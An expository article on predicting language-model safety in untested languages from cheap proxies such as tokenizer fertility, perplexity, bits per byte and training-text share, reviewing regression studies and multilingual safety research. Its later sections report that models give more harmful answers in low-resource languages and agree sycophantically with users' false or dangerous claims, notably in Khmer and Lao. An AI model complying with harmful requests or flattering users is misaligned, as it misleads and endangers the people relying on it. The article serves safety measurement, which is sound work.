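# Predicting language model safety in untested languages from capability and tokenizer measures

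## What is being predicted, and from what

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies that release these models train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or building a weapon. They then test a model's safety by sending it a fixed list of harmful requests and counting how many it declines. Most of these tests are in English, but the models answer in scores of languages, including some that their developers never set out to support.

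Suppose a developer has measured one model's refusal rate in ten languages, and people start writing to it in an eleventh, Amharic. The developer has no Amharic version of the test, and nobody on the team can read the model's answers. The developer could pay translators and native-speaking graders, but would have to pay again for each new language. Other measures for Amharic are available at almost no cost, such as how much Amharic text is on the web, how many tokens the model splits Amharic words into, and how well it predicts or translates Amharic sentences. A measure used in place of an unmeasured safety rate is called a proxy. The developer wants to know whether any proxy, or several together, would come close to the refusal rate that the test would have found.

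The average score across the ten known languages is an unreliable predictor of safety in an untested language. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reprints harmlessness scores in ten languages for Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023. Nine of the languages average about 75, but Bengali scores 18.4.

### How few languages have a test

The same work is mainly a survey of how narrow the testing is. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology. They excluded the 28% that were unrelated to safety and recorded which languages the rest studied. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in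 2024. Afrikaans appears in only one paper, which also covers some thirty other languages. About half of the English-only papers don't state that they studied English.

Developers' own reports also cover little multilingual safety work. Of 24 top-ranked models with published system reports, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 had reports that described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) in more than one language. The report on Llama 3, Meta's open model family, gives red-teaming results for eight languages, six of which have plenty of text online. Other groups then adapted the model for Indonesian, which Meta's safety evaluation had not covered.

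The survey searched abstracts for the words "safe" and "safety" at one family of venues, so it misses papers that use terms such as "toxicity" or "abuse" instead, and it stops in 2024. Newer tests, such as *TukaBench* (2026), a set of prompts for African languages, cover only a small part of what had not been tested.

### The outcomes

A model can respond to a harmful request in several ways. It may decline, and the refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines. It may give a usable harmful answer, and the harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it answers this way. It may also show that it didn't understand the request by repeating it, changing the topic, or producing incoherent text. These replies are called incomprehension responses and count as neither refusals nor harmful compliance.

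Given 100 harmful requests in Amharic, a model might decline 60, give usable harmful answers to 15 and misunderstand 25. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would put harmful compliance at 40%, nearly three times the actual 15%. In another language, the model might also decline 60 but understand the other 40 and give usable harmful answers to all of them. The model is far more dangerous in the second language, but even a perfect prediction of refusal rates would not show this, because the two rates are identical.

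The opposite mistake is to count a reply as a refusal because no harm was found in it. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) studied models that read a retrieved web page before they answer, using a grader that marked a reply non-harmful whenever it contained no harmful help. An automated audit then sorted 200 of those non-harmful replies, in Chinese and Hindi, from four fairly small models. It classed only 40.0% as genuine refusals. Another 51.5% either declined because of the language or failed to produce anything usable. The audit may have misjudged some replies, but such errors are unlikely to explain why so few were genuine refusals.

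A careless grader will count a reply that declines because of the language ("I can only help in English") as a refusal, even though the model would have declined a harmless request too. This is one reason to send harmless requests as well and record the share that the model refuses, usually called the over-refusal rate. A model that refuses everything in Amharic has a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests but is useless. *TukaBench* sorts replies to safe prompts into compliance, refusal, and deflection (off-target or incoherent output), and deflection matters as much here as it does for harmful prompts.

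All these rates carry sampling error, which is about ten percentage points either way with 100 requests and a true refusal rate of 50%. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) used 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each language, which reduces the error to about four points for the harmful set. No proxy can be expected to predict a rate more precisely than the test measures it.

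### Tokenizer fertility

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one, which its tokenizer takes from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the usual way to build that vocabulary, which starts with single characters, repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a body of text as a new unit, and stops when the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Common English words soon become single tokens. If the text contained little Amharic, few Amharic pairs are frequent enough to merge, so the tokenizer splits Amharic words into small pieces.

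Fertility measures how far this goes:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer uses per word. If a tokenizer turns a 10-word English sentence into 12 tokens, its fertility is 1.2. If it needs 32 tokens for an 8-word translation, its fertility is 4.0. The texts compared should have the same meaning, since a difference in topic or style could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between languages. *The African Language Tax* (2026) therefore uses only parallel text (the same passages in every language).

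Fertility is about the easiest proxy to obtain, because measuring it requires only the tokenizer and some text, without running the model. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, found that token counts from free local tokenizers were within 1.8% of those reported by commercial services. On parallel text, fertility averaged 1.23 tokens per word for English and 3.09 for Greek across six tokenizers, but the Greek figure ranged from 2.29 to 5.73 depending on the tokenizer. A developer therefore has to measure fertility with the tokenizer of the model in question.

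Fertility is tokens divided by words, and the words are harder to count than the tokens. Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese do not put spaces between words, and Serrano and colleagues point out that segmenting Chinese may require choosing an arbitrary convention. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) treats fertility as undefined for such scripts and reports tokens per 100 characters alongside it. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers over 100 languages, counts words in some languages and characters in others, and acknowledges that the resulting values are not comparable. Word counts can also be a problem in languages that use spaces. In isiXhosa or Kinyarwanda, one long word can express as much as an English clause. *The African Language Tax* also flags the Ethiopic script, used to write Amharic, because standard software does not reliably find its word boundaries. A regression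 that combines these figures into a single "fertility" variable is partly measuring spelling conventions.

An average also hides its parts. Imagine a language in which the tokenizer splits every word in two, and another in which it keeps half the words whole and breaks the other half into three. Both have a fertility of 2.0. Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fertility*, propose a measure that separates them, the single-token retention rate:

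retention = 100 × (words the tokenizer keeps as one token) ÷ (words on the list)

The first language scores 0 and the second 50. Nayeem and colleagues measured retention on lists of 1,000 common words in seven languages with six tokenizers. Of the four languages for which they give fertility figures, Chinese has the highest fertility, at 1.8 to 2.4 tokens per word compared with about 1.2 for English. Chinese does better on retention because the tokenizers keep many Chinese words whole, and Hindi scores lowest with all six. High fertility in Chinese may therefore reflect the script and the word-splitting rule more than neglect by whoever built the vocabulary, but fertility alone cannot distinguish these causes. Nayeem and colleagues did not test whether retention predicts anything about a model's behaviour.

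### Perplexity, and why it misleads across languages

Fertility concerns the tokenizer alone. Perplexity concerns the model. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The calculation takes the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, computes −ln(p), which is large when the model found that token unlikely, and adds these up over the text. Call the total loss L, measured in nats (units of natural logarithm), and the number of tokens N. Then:

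perplexity = exp(L ÷ N)

A perplexity of 28 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and the lowest possible value is 1. The measure uses ordinary text and needs no labels, translators or graders, which is much of its appeal for languages with few resources. It does need the model's probabilities, which developers have but outside users of commercial services often don't. The text must also be new to the model, because, as Serrano and colleagues warn, a model tested on its own training data can show a perplexity close to 1.

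Perplexity works well within one language and one tokenizer, but dividing by the number of tokens, N, distorts comparisons across languages. If the earlier sentence, with 12 tokens in English and 32 in translation, is equally hard to predict in both languages, with a total loss of 40 nats in each, the loss per token is 40 ÷ 12, or 3.33, in English and 40 ÷ 32, or 1.25, in translation. The perplexities are then about 28 and 3.5. The model appears eight times better at the translation purely because its tokenizer cut the text into more pieces. Once the first bytes of a letter are known, the rest are often easy to guess, which lowers the average loss.

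*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare models across languages, shows this happening with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English only:

| Language | Perplexity per token | Average total loss per sentence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.77 | 99.34 |
| Chinese | 32.83 | 277.67 |
| Arabic | 12.22 | 251.00 |
| Russian | 9.45 | 248.56 |

GPT-2 has its best perplexity in Russian, a language it hardly knows. The sentences are translations of each other, so the figures in the right-hand column can be compared across languages, and there English is best by a wide margin. Together, the two columns imply about 25 tokens per sentence in English and about 110 in Russian. A developer who used the left-hand column to predict safety would in effect be using fertility with the sign reversed, because a language split into more tokens would appear to be one the model handles better.

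The usual repair is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters, since the byte count does not depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = L ÷ (bytes × ln 2)

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a guide to testing practice, lists bits per byte among its tokenizer-independent measures. Bits per byte is no harder to compute than perplexity, and it removes the token count from the denominator, but it makes the score depend on the script. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a character in most other scripts takes two or three. If the English sentence above takes 60 bytes and its translation takes 150, the same loss of 40 nats, or 57.7 bits, gives 0.96 bits per byte for English and 0.38 for the translation. The translation still looks easier, but only because it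 takes up more bytes.

Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024) measured how large this effect is in real languages in *A Bit of a Problem*. They define a language's byte premium as the number of bytes it needs to express some content divided by the number English needs for the same content. For Burmese it is 5.10. A model that predicted the same content equally well in both languages would have about a fifth as many bits per byte in Burmese as in English.

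Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, rewrite it as tokens per byte multiplied by loss per token, then consider models that have learned nothing and assign equal probability to every token in their vocabulary. These models would all score the same if the measure were independent of the tokenizer, but their scores vary with vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary lowers tokens per byte and raises loss per token, and the two effects don't cancel. The best score occurs at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens for English, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. So when two models differ in bits per byte on Hindi, some of the difference may come from their tokenizers.

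*Apples to Apples?* recommends skipping the division and comparing the total loss on parallel sentences, as in the right-hand column above. In the worked example, this correctly gives 40 for both languages. The paper's rankings of English against German stabilized at around 500 sentences, but some languages still lack even that many reliable translations. The method also assumes that a sentence and its translation carry about the same amount of information, which linguists dispute.

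### Translation ability, benchmark scores and the amount of text

Translation quality is a more direct sign of what the tested model can do in a language. The model translates a set of sentences, and a program compares its output with a human reference. The oldest common score, BLEU, takes the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, computes their geometric mean and applies a penalty if the output is too short. This requires one run of the model and a set of reference translations, which the public FLORES-200 set provides for more than 200 languages. Translation from Amharic into English mostly tests whether the model understands Amharic, while translation into Amharic tests whether it can write the language. BLEU gives low scores to good translations that are worded differently from the reference. It also counts words, which Thai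 and Burmese do not separate with spaces.

This is different from the quality of the test prompts' translation. A person, or more often a program, translates the English list of harmful requests into a language such as Amharic. If the result is garbled, a model with excellent Amharic may reply that it does not understand. If the translation has lost the harmful part, the model may give a helpful and harmless answer, which a grader who looks only at the English original may record as dangerous. In both cases, the result is due to the translation, not the model. Native speakers can check the prompts, which costs money. A cheaper check is to translate them back into English and compare, though the second program may correct the first one's errors and so hide them. The two quantities are easy to confuse because both tend to be low in languages with little text online, which have worse translation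 programs and weaker language models. A study that finds more odd behaviour where "translation quality" is low has to specify which of the two it measured.

General benchmark scores are simpler to define. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and guessing on a four-option test earns about 25%. The main difficulty is getting questions in each language, but Belebele, a set of reading-comprehension questions, already exists in 122 language variants. Translated sets like this ask the same questions in every language. Tests written separately for each country fit local knowledge better, but as *Apples to Apples?* observes, equal scores on two of them do not mean equal ability, because nobody has matched their difficulty.

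Resource level is the amount of text in a language that was available for training. Developers seldom publish the mixture they used, so researchers fall back on the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages:

share = Common Crawl text in the language ÷ all Common Crawl text

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* classes a language as high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low if it is below 0.1%. This figure is easy to look up, but it doesn't show how much of the language a particular model was trained on. It is the same for a developer who collected extra Amharic and for one who filtered it out. Some developers publish the size of their training data in each language, but byte premiums distort those sizes, because languages need different numbers of bytes to express the same content.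 Arnett and colleagues calculate that a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English.

Another candidate predictor is a harmfulness score based on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. The same study of low-resource languages averages the activations over harmful prompts, subtracts the average over harmless ones, and scales the result to length one to get a direction v. For a new prompt x with activations h(x), the score is the dot product h(x) · v, which is higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The score requires access to the model's internals and a set of harmful and harmless prompts in the language, so it is more demanding than any measure above, but the developer doesn't have to grade answers.

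### From a correlation to a prediction

Given refusal rates and a proxy such as tokenizer fertility for ten languages, most people first compute a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that summarizes how closely the ten points follow a straight line. A correlation of −1 means that refusal falls in a perfectly straight line as fertility rises, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relation. A rank correlation compares only the order of the languages on the two measures and ignores the distances between them.

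A correlation gives the developer no figure for Amharic. Regression does. It draws the line

predicted refusal rate = a + b × fertility

and chooses a and b to make the squared errors over the ten languages as small as possible. If the fit came out at a = 100 and b = −10 (invented figures), a language with a fertility of 4.0 would get a predicted refusal rate of 60%. The calculation yields such a number whether or not the relation holds beyond the ten languages. It can also look far better than it is. Give a regression nine proxies and a constant, and it can in general pass through ten refusal rates exactly, even if the "proxies" are random digits.

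A held-out language test guards against this. The researcher fits the line on nine of the ten languages, predicts the refusal rate for the tenth, records the error, and repeats this for each language. The errors show how well the method predicts refusal rates in languages it has not seen, which is what the developer needs it to do. To tell whether the proxy helps, the researcher must compare these errors with those of a guess that uses no proxy, such as the average refusal rate of the other nine languages.

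Arnett and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their byte premiums, which they wanted to estimate for languages with no parallel text. Their fullest regression used a language's family, script, script type and variety of characters, while the simplest used only script type and variety of characters. They tested each regression on languages left out of the fit. When at least five languages in the data shared the language's script, the fullest regression did best, with a typical error of 0.261 against 0.290 for the simplest. For languages with rarer scripts, the fullest had an error of 0.770 against 0.589 for the simplest. The extra detail came from well-covered languages and made predictions worse where data were thin. A developer who has data on ten well-resourced languages and wants to predict safety in Amharic would probably face the same problem.

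## How well cheap measures predict ability across languages

Researchers have tried for years to predict how accurately a model would do ordinary tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, in languages that have no test for them. They have less experience predicting safety. Predicting refusal rates in Amharic from tokenizer fertility or the amount of Amharic text applies the same method to a different outcome. For accuracy, the method fills gaps well when a language already has some scores, but it often does little better than a plain average when a language has none.

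### Filling in a table of scores

Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues (*Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models*, 2021) worked with mBERT and XLM-R, two older models that label text in about 100 languages rather than write replies. A developer first trains such a model on raw text, then fine-tunes it (trains it further) on labelled examples of one task, often in a single language. The model can then do the task in other languages, though usually less well.

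The method starts with known scores. Srinivasan and colleagues fine-tuned each model in one language at a time and tested it in many, which gave them a grid with a row for each fine-tuning language and a column for each test language. For XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the 15-by-15 grid held 225 scores. The grid for tagging parts of speech held 957, and the one for finding names in text held 1,600.

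They then described each cell with four numbers. Two describe the test language alone: the logarithm of the amount of text the model was trained on in that language, and a score for how common the language's grammatical features are across the model's training data. The other two compare the test language with the fine-tuning language, by the share of word pieces they have in common and by the distance between their grammars. They trained a regression program called XGBoost to predict a score from these four numbers. It builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, so it can fit patterns that a straight line would miss.

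Finally, they hid some of the scores and had the program predict them. In one version they hid a single cell, so the program still had scores for the test language in other rows. In the other, a held-out language test, they hid the language's whole column and compared the program's errors with those of the plain average. The errors below are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Model and task | One missing cell | A new language | Plain average for a new language |
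|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, XNLI | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| mBERT, parts of speech | 6.4 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| mBERT, names | 9.4 | 15.5 | 13.7 |
| XLM-R, XNLI | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| XLM-R, parts of speech | 8.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| XLM-R, names | 8.6 | 12.9 | 12.5 |

For a new language, the program's error was larger than the plain average's in three of the six cases and never smaller by more than half a point. Scores on XNLI vary so little that the average is only about three points off, so the small errors on that test are less impressive than they look.

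In a table of safety results with a row for each model version and a column for each language, a developer who tested last year's version in Amharic and wants a figure for this year's has a single cell to fill, while a developer with no Amharic safety results is missing the whole column.

More data helped somewhat in a second experiment, in which Srinivasan and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on many different mixtures of languages and tried three sets of features. With the best set for each task, the error for a new language was 6.9 points for parts of speech (7.9 for the average), 7.4 for names (9.5) and 2.4 for XNLI (5.4). But the best set differed between tasks, and a developer without scores in the new language could not check which to use. The part-of-speech errors were under five points for many languages but ranged widely for others, including Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

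The program was much better at ranking languages. Given one new language and one it had already seen, it correctly predicted which would score higher in 95.5% to 98.3% of comparisons, depending on the task. A developer could use a prediction that Amharic will probably score below Hindi to decide which language to test next, but not to support a claim that the model refuses at least 90% of harmful requests in Amharic.

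### One score per language

Srinivasan and colleagues had up to 40 scores for each test language because they could vary the fine-tuning language. A chat model answers in every language without this fine-tuning, so a developer who tests one model once has a single score per language. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2022) worked in conditions closer to the developer's in *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models*. They fine-tuned only in English on 11 tasks, and for seven of those tasks they had scores in ten languages or fewer. They also added two tokenizer measures to the features, fertility and the share of words that the tokenizer splits. The second is roughly the reverse of the single-token retention rate.

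In tests that left out one language at a time, the average of XLM-R's scores in the other languages was off by 6.89 points. XGBoost reduced this error to 6.12, and a linear regression that drops weak features reduced it to 5.51. On the seven tasks with the fewest languages, XGBoost did worse than this average, with an error of 6.18 points against 5.53.

Using the language's average score on the other tasks as the prediction gave an error of 5.98 points, slightly lower than XGBoost's. The best method pooled all 11 tasks in one regression and reduced the error to 4.98. Both methods used the model's scores on other tasks in the "new" language, which the developer in the Amharic example may not have. Ordinary benchmark scores are fairly easy to get, so this is a reasonable way to predict one kind of accuracy from another, but it doesn't show that the same scores would predict a refusal rate.

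Ahuja and colleagues also ran a harder test. They fitted the regressions only on well-resourced languages, such as English, German and Chinese, and predicted scores for languages such as Swahili and Bengali. Most developers who want to know about safety in a language like Amharic are in this situation. For XLM-R, both single-task regressions did worse than the plain average. Pooling the tasks cut the error by about 18% relative to the better of the two.

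The tokenizer measures gave mixed results. In one pooled regression for XLM-R, fertility received no weight on any task, while the share of split words mattered for tasks that require a decision about each token. For mBERT, fertility mattered for those tasks instead. The two measures overlap so much that a regression can use either, so there is little reason to think the one it used is more important.

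### Translating the test instead

Instead of predicting a model's score in a new language, a developer could machine-translate the English test. Ahuja, Dandapat and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets*, compared this approach with regression for mBERT on four tasks. On the three tasks whose real test sets were human translations of English ones, machine translation had roughly half the error of the plain average (2.70 points compared with 5.32 on XNLI). Regression beat machine translation on one of these three tasks and came second on the other two.

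The fourth task, TyDiQA-GoldP, used questions collected separately in each language. Machine translation was off by 7.77 points, no better in practice than the average at 7.82, while the two regressions were off by 5.04 and 4.73. Machine-translated tests therefore gave good estimates of scores on human-translated tests, but poor estimates of scores on questions originally written in the language. A machine-translated safety test could go wrong in the same way, even if every sentence were translated correctly, because people who write to a chatbot in Amharic do not translate their requests from English.

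### Small models as stand-ins

Anugraha, Winata and colleagues (2024) added a more direct feature in *ProxyLM*, the score of a stand-in model that takes less compute, on the same test. They used it to predict how well two translation models, M2M100 and NLLB, each with more than a billion parameters, would perform after fine-tuning. The stand-ins were a model with 100 million parameters, another with 330 million, and the two large models before fine-tuning. They fitted a regression to the stand-ins' scores and features of the languages and the data.

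With one language left out, the best earlier regression had a typical error of 9.2 points for M2M100 and 12.8 for NLLB, measured on a version of BLEU that counts word pieces instead of words. Anugraha and colleagues reduced these errors to 3.7 and 4.9. For languages absent from M2M100's first round of training, the error fell by a factor of 1.84. They also predicted how well Llama 3 and Aya 23, two models with eight billion parameters, would recognize the purpose of a user's command in 51 languages. The error fell from 5.6 points to 4.4 for Llama 3 and from 15.5 to 11.1 for Aya 23.

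The method still requires a test in the new language, because the stand-in has to be tested in that language too. It saves computing time, as intended, but the developer in the Amharic example is short of translators and graders. Stand-ins would be more useful to someone who already had an Amharic safety test and wanted to estimate results for a dozen large models without running all of them.

Predictions can fail badly for languages outside the data. Anugraha and colleagues used a cubic polynomial, one of the rival methods, to predict NLLB's scores, which have a maximum of 100. Its typical error was 15.6 points when they hid results at random and 236 points when they hid a whole language.

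### High scores on a random split

The difference between hiding random results and hiding languages matters when interpreting *Beyond Data Quantity* (Bagheri Nezhad, Agrawal and Pokharel, 2024), which covers many more languages than the earlier work. The researchers tested 14 models from the Bloom, BloomZ and XGLM families in 204 languages, on sorting texts by topic and translating into English. They then tried ten kinds of regression to predict the scores from 12 features, including model size, the language's share of the training data, the overlap between languages' tokens and the countries where people speak each language.

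They measured success with R², which compares the regression's errors with those of the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the regression ÷ sum of squared errors of the average)

The best regression in each setting reached an R² between 0.553 and 0.950, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Simpler methods often had a negative R², meaning they did worse than predicting the average.

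These figures look much stronger than anything from 2021 or 2022, but Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues split the data 80–20 and do not say they held out whole languages. Each language appears once for every model size. Unless they kept these entries together, a regression tested on Bloom's Swahili score at one size could have been trained on its Swahili score at another. The test would then be predicting missing scores for languages already in the training data, which was also the easy case for Srinivasan and colleagues.

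R² can also be high when errors are large. For BloomZ translating without examples, R² was 0.918, but the mean squared error was 37.4, which implies a typical error of about six BLEU points. R² was still high because BloomZ's scores varied so much between languages. A feature that matters for a new language may add little when the regression was already fitted on data from that language, so low errors don't support Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues' conclusion that they left out no important feature.

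### Fertility and accuracy in newer models

Later work has concentrated on the tokenizer. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2024 and early 2025 multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, on five subjects from elementary mathematics to international law. They could measure fertility for ten of the models, and they fitted a separate line of accuracy on fertility for each of these models in each subject, 50 lines in all.

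All 50 lines slope downward, so higher fertility went with lower accuracy. The slope was significant at the 5% level in 24 cases, compared with the two or three expected by chance, and 12 remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The consistent direction is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the lines all rest on the same few languages and the same five sets of questions and so are far from independent.

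The steepest line belongs to Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics:

predicted accuracy = 95.3 − 18.5 × fertility

When fertility rises from two tokens per word to three, the prediction falls from about 58% to about 40%. For DeepSeek R1 on general facts, the slope is close to zero and fertility predicts nothing.

R² ranged from 0.000 to 0.523 over the 50 lines and was below 0.10 in 14 of them. The typical error is roughly √(1 − R²) times the error from always predicting the average, so fertility removes about 31% of the error at the highest R², 0.523, and 5% at 0.10. Both figures overstate how well fertility would predict results in a new language, because Lundin and colleagues left no languages out of the fit.

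The fitted line with the best value is also hard to interpret, because it is for Aya 23 on mathematics, where the model was mostly guessing. The model averaged 25.8% in the African languages, and random guessing would score 25%.

Fertility predicted ability best in microeconomics and geography and worst in general facts, where no result remained significant after the correction. The languages, models and tokenizers were the same for every subject. A proxy that predicts scores fairly well on one multiple-choice exam can fail on another, so a developer needs separate evidence before using it to predict refusals. Lundin and colleagues also note that languages with high fertility tend to have little training text, and they don't separate the effects of the two.

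### Comparing languages or comparing tokenizers

A tokenizer measure can differ between languages for a single model, or between models for a single language. The developer in the Amharic example has one model and wants to compare languages, but several well-known results come from comparing models on the same language.

Chiu (2026), in *TokLens*, made both comparisons and got different results. The first compared 22 models' tokenizer measures with their scores on English benchmarks. The strongest rank correlation was −0.38, between average fertility and MMLU-Pro, a hard exam in many subjects. None of the 77 correlations was significant after correction. The ones he highlighted as strongest weakened further when he controlled for model size, because larger models tended to have both better tokenizers and better scores.

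The second comparison used MMLU-ProX, a multilingual version of the exam. Here tokenizer measures did predict which languages a model would do well in. The coefficient for single-token retention was 18.5 times its standard error, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Chiu also looked at Qwen2.5, a family of models in several sizes that share one tokenizer. Accuracy rose faster with model size in languages where the tokenizer kept more words whole (a rank correlation of 0.91). Because the tokenizer was the same throughout, the remaining confound, which Chiu acknowledges, is training data, since languages whose words the tokenizer keeps whole usually have plenty of text.

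In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained language models with 1.27 billion parameters that were identical except for the tokenizer, then correlated 14 tokenizer measures with the models' bits per byte. The main analysis covers 29 tokenizers. Each has one fertility figure, averaged over languages, and one average bits-per-byte figure, so the correlation is across tokenizers, not languages.

On the 31 languages in the training data, higher fertility went with slightly worse bits per byte, but the correlation was only 0.22 and not significant. On all 215 languages in the test, most of which the models had never trained on, the correlation was −0.57. Lower bits per byte is better, so tokenizers that cut text into more pieces tended to give better results there. This reversal is uncertain, because the correlation shrank to −0.37 and was no longer significant when Meister measured fertility on web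 text instead of the parallel sentences.

The −0.57 is some evidence that a developer who replaces a tokenizer with one of lower fertility should not count on better performance. One tokenizer in the experiment treated languages almost equally and had close to the lowest fertility, yet its model was among the worst of its kind at predicting text in the trained languages. Meister suggests, without having tested it, that the tokenizer reserved many vocabulary entries for languages with little text, and that those entries appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn them. The −0.57 is not evidence that models do better in languages with high fertility, and it can't be used to predict whether a given model will handle Amharic better or worse than Hindi.

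Rényi efficiency, which is higher when a tokenizer uses its vocabulary more evenly, did much better than fertility in the same experiment. Its correlation with bits per byte was −0.80 on the trained languages. Fertility is popular because it is simple, but it may not be the best tokenizer measure even for predicting ability.

### From accuracy to refusals

A developer who has tested ten languages but has no Amharic scores could probably guess roughly where Amharic would rank in accuracy, but a prediction of its actual score might be no more accurate than the average of the other ten. If the developer also had Amharic scores from a few ordinary benchmarks, results for XLM-R suggest they could predict another Amharic accuracy score to within perhaps five points.

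To predict a refusal rate from predicted ability, the developer also needs to know how refusal varies with ability, and errors in the ability prediction carry over into the refusal prediction. For example, if refusal fell by two points for every point of accuracy lost (an invented figure), a five-point error in predicted accuracy would become a ten-point error in predicted refusal, even if the relation between ability and refusal were exact.

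Better ability in a language could make a model more or less safe in it. Measures of language ability have some success in predicting accuracy because a model that understands a question better will usually answer it correctly more often. Understanding a harmful request better may make a model more likely to recognize the harm and decline, but it also makes the model more capable of carrying out the request.

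## The view that weak language ability means weak safety

The strongest reason to expect capability and tokenizer measures to predict refusal is that a model has to recognize a request as harmful before it can refuse it for that reason, and it can't do this in a language it doesn't understand. How well it understands a language depends largely on how much text in that language its developers trained it on. Fertility and perplexity (once corrected for token counts) also reflect the amount of training text. The less Amharic the training text contains, the more pieces the tokenizer cuts Amharic words into, and the worse the model predicts Amharic sentences. On this view, ability, fertility and refusal in Amharic share a cause, so a developer can learn something about refusal by measuring fertility, which takes much less work.

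Much of this view has support. In the African languages that Lundin and colleagues tested, accuracy fell as fertility rose and averaged 30 points below English. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that small models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam, gave fewer harmful answers to direct requests, though it compared models, not languages. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), an early multilingual safety test, Deng, Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to give unsafe answers in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Newer open models still show a gap. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, their average refusal rate fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones.

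The argument can be written as an equation:

refusal rate = u × q + (1 − u) × g

Here u is the share of harmful requests that the model understands, q is the share of understood requests that it declines, and g is the share of requests it doesn't understand that it declines. The view holds only if q is about the same in every language and g is close to zero. A model that understands 60% of harmful requests in Amharic and declines 95% of those would then refuse about 57% of all harmful requests in that language, and anything that predicts u would predict refusal. If q differs between languages, a developer could know u exactly and still mispredict the refusal rate. If g is larger than q, the refusal rate rises as understanding gets worse.

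*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of prompts written partly in English and partly in another language, makes a similar distinction. Training on raw text could affect whether a model recognizes harmful content, while the languages used in safety training could affect whether it then refuses. To separate these effects, researchers would need to know how much of each language was used in each stage, and to vary one stage at a time.

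### Agreement in 38 languages

The most extensive evidence for this view comes from *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In each prompt, a user states an opinion or a plan and invites the model to agree. One user, for example, has started an all-meat diet and suggests that plants are mostly toxic. Shah and colleagues prepared 150 prompts on each of 33 topics and machine-translated them from English into 37 other languages. They gave all 188,100 prompts to each of six open models with between 7 and 24 billion parameters. Seventeen topics were neutral, 12 were controversial, and four, including illegal activities and substance use, were safety-critical.

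The models did not write any answers. For each prompt the researchers supplied two fixed replies, one agreeing with the user and one declining or disagreeing, and computed how likely the model found each:

score of a reply = (sum of ln p over its tokens) ÷ (number of tokens)

If the agreeing reply scored higher, the model counted as agreeing. This forced choice is useful for languages that a model can barely write, because no grader has to read the language or decide whether a garbled answer was agreement.

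Shah and colleagues put 19 languages in a high-resource tier, 14 in a low-resource tier, and five in a tier they call "zero-shot". These five (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) hardly appear in the data used to train models to follow instructions. The table shows how often each model preferred the agreeing reply.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | "Zero-shot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
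| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models agreed more often in the third tier than in the first, by 11.1 to 36.4 points. The gap was largest for Sarvam-M, a model specialized for Indian languages. It did slightly better in the low-resource tier than in the high-resource tier, which makes sense because 11 of the 14 low-resource languages are South Asian. Its agreement rate almost tripled in the third tier.

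Between the first and third tiers, the rate at which Qwen preferred the agreeing reply rose by 19.8 points on safety-critical topics, no smaller an increase than the 18.2 points on neutral ones. In languages such as Khmer and Lao, several models preferred the agreeing reply on safety-critical topics more than 70% of the time.

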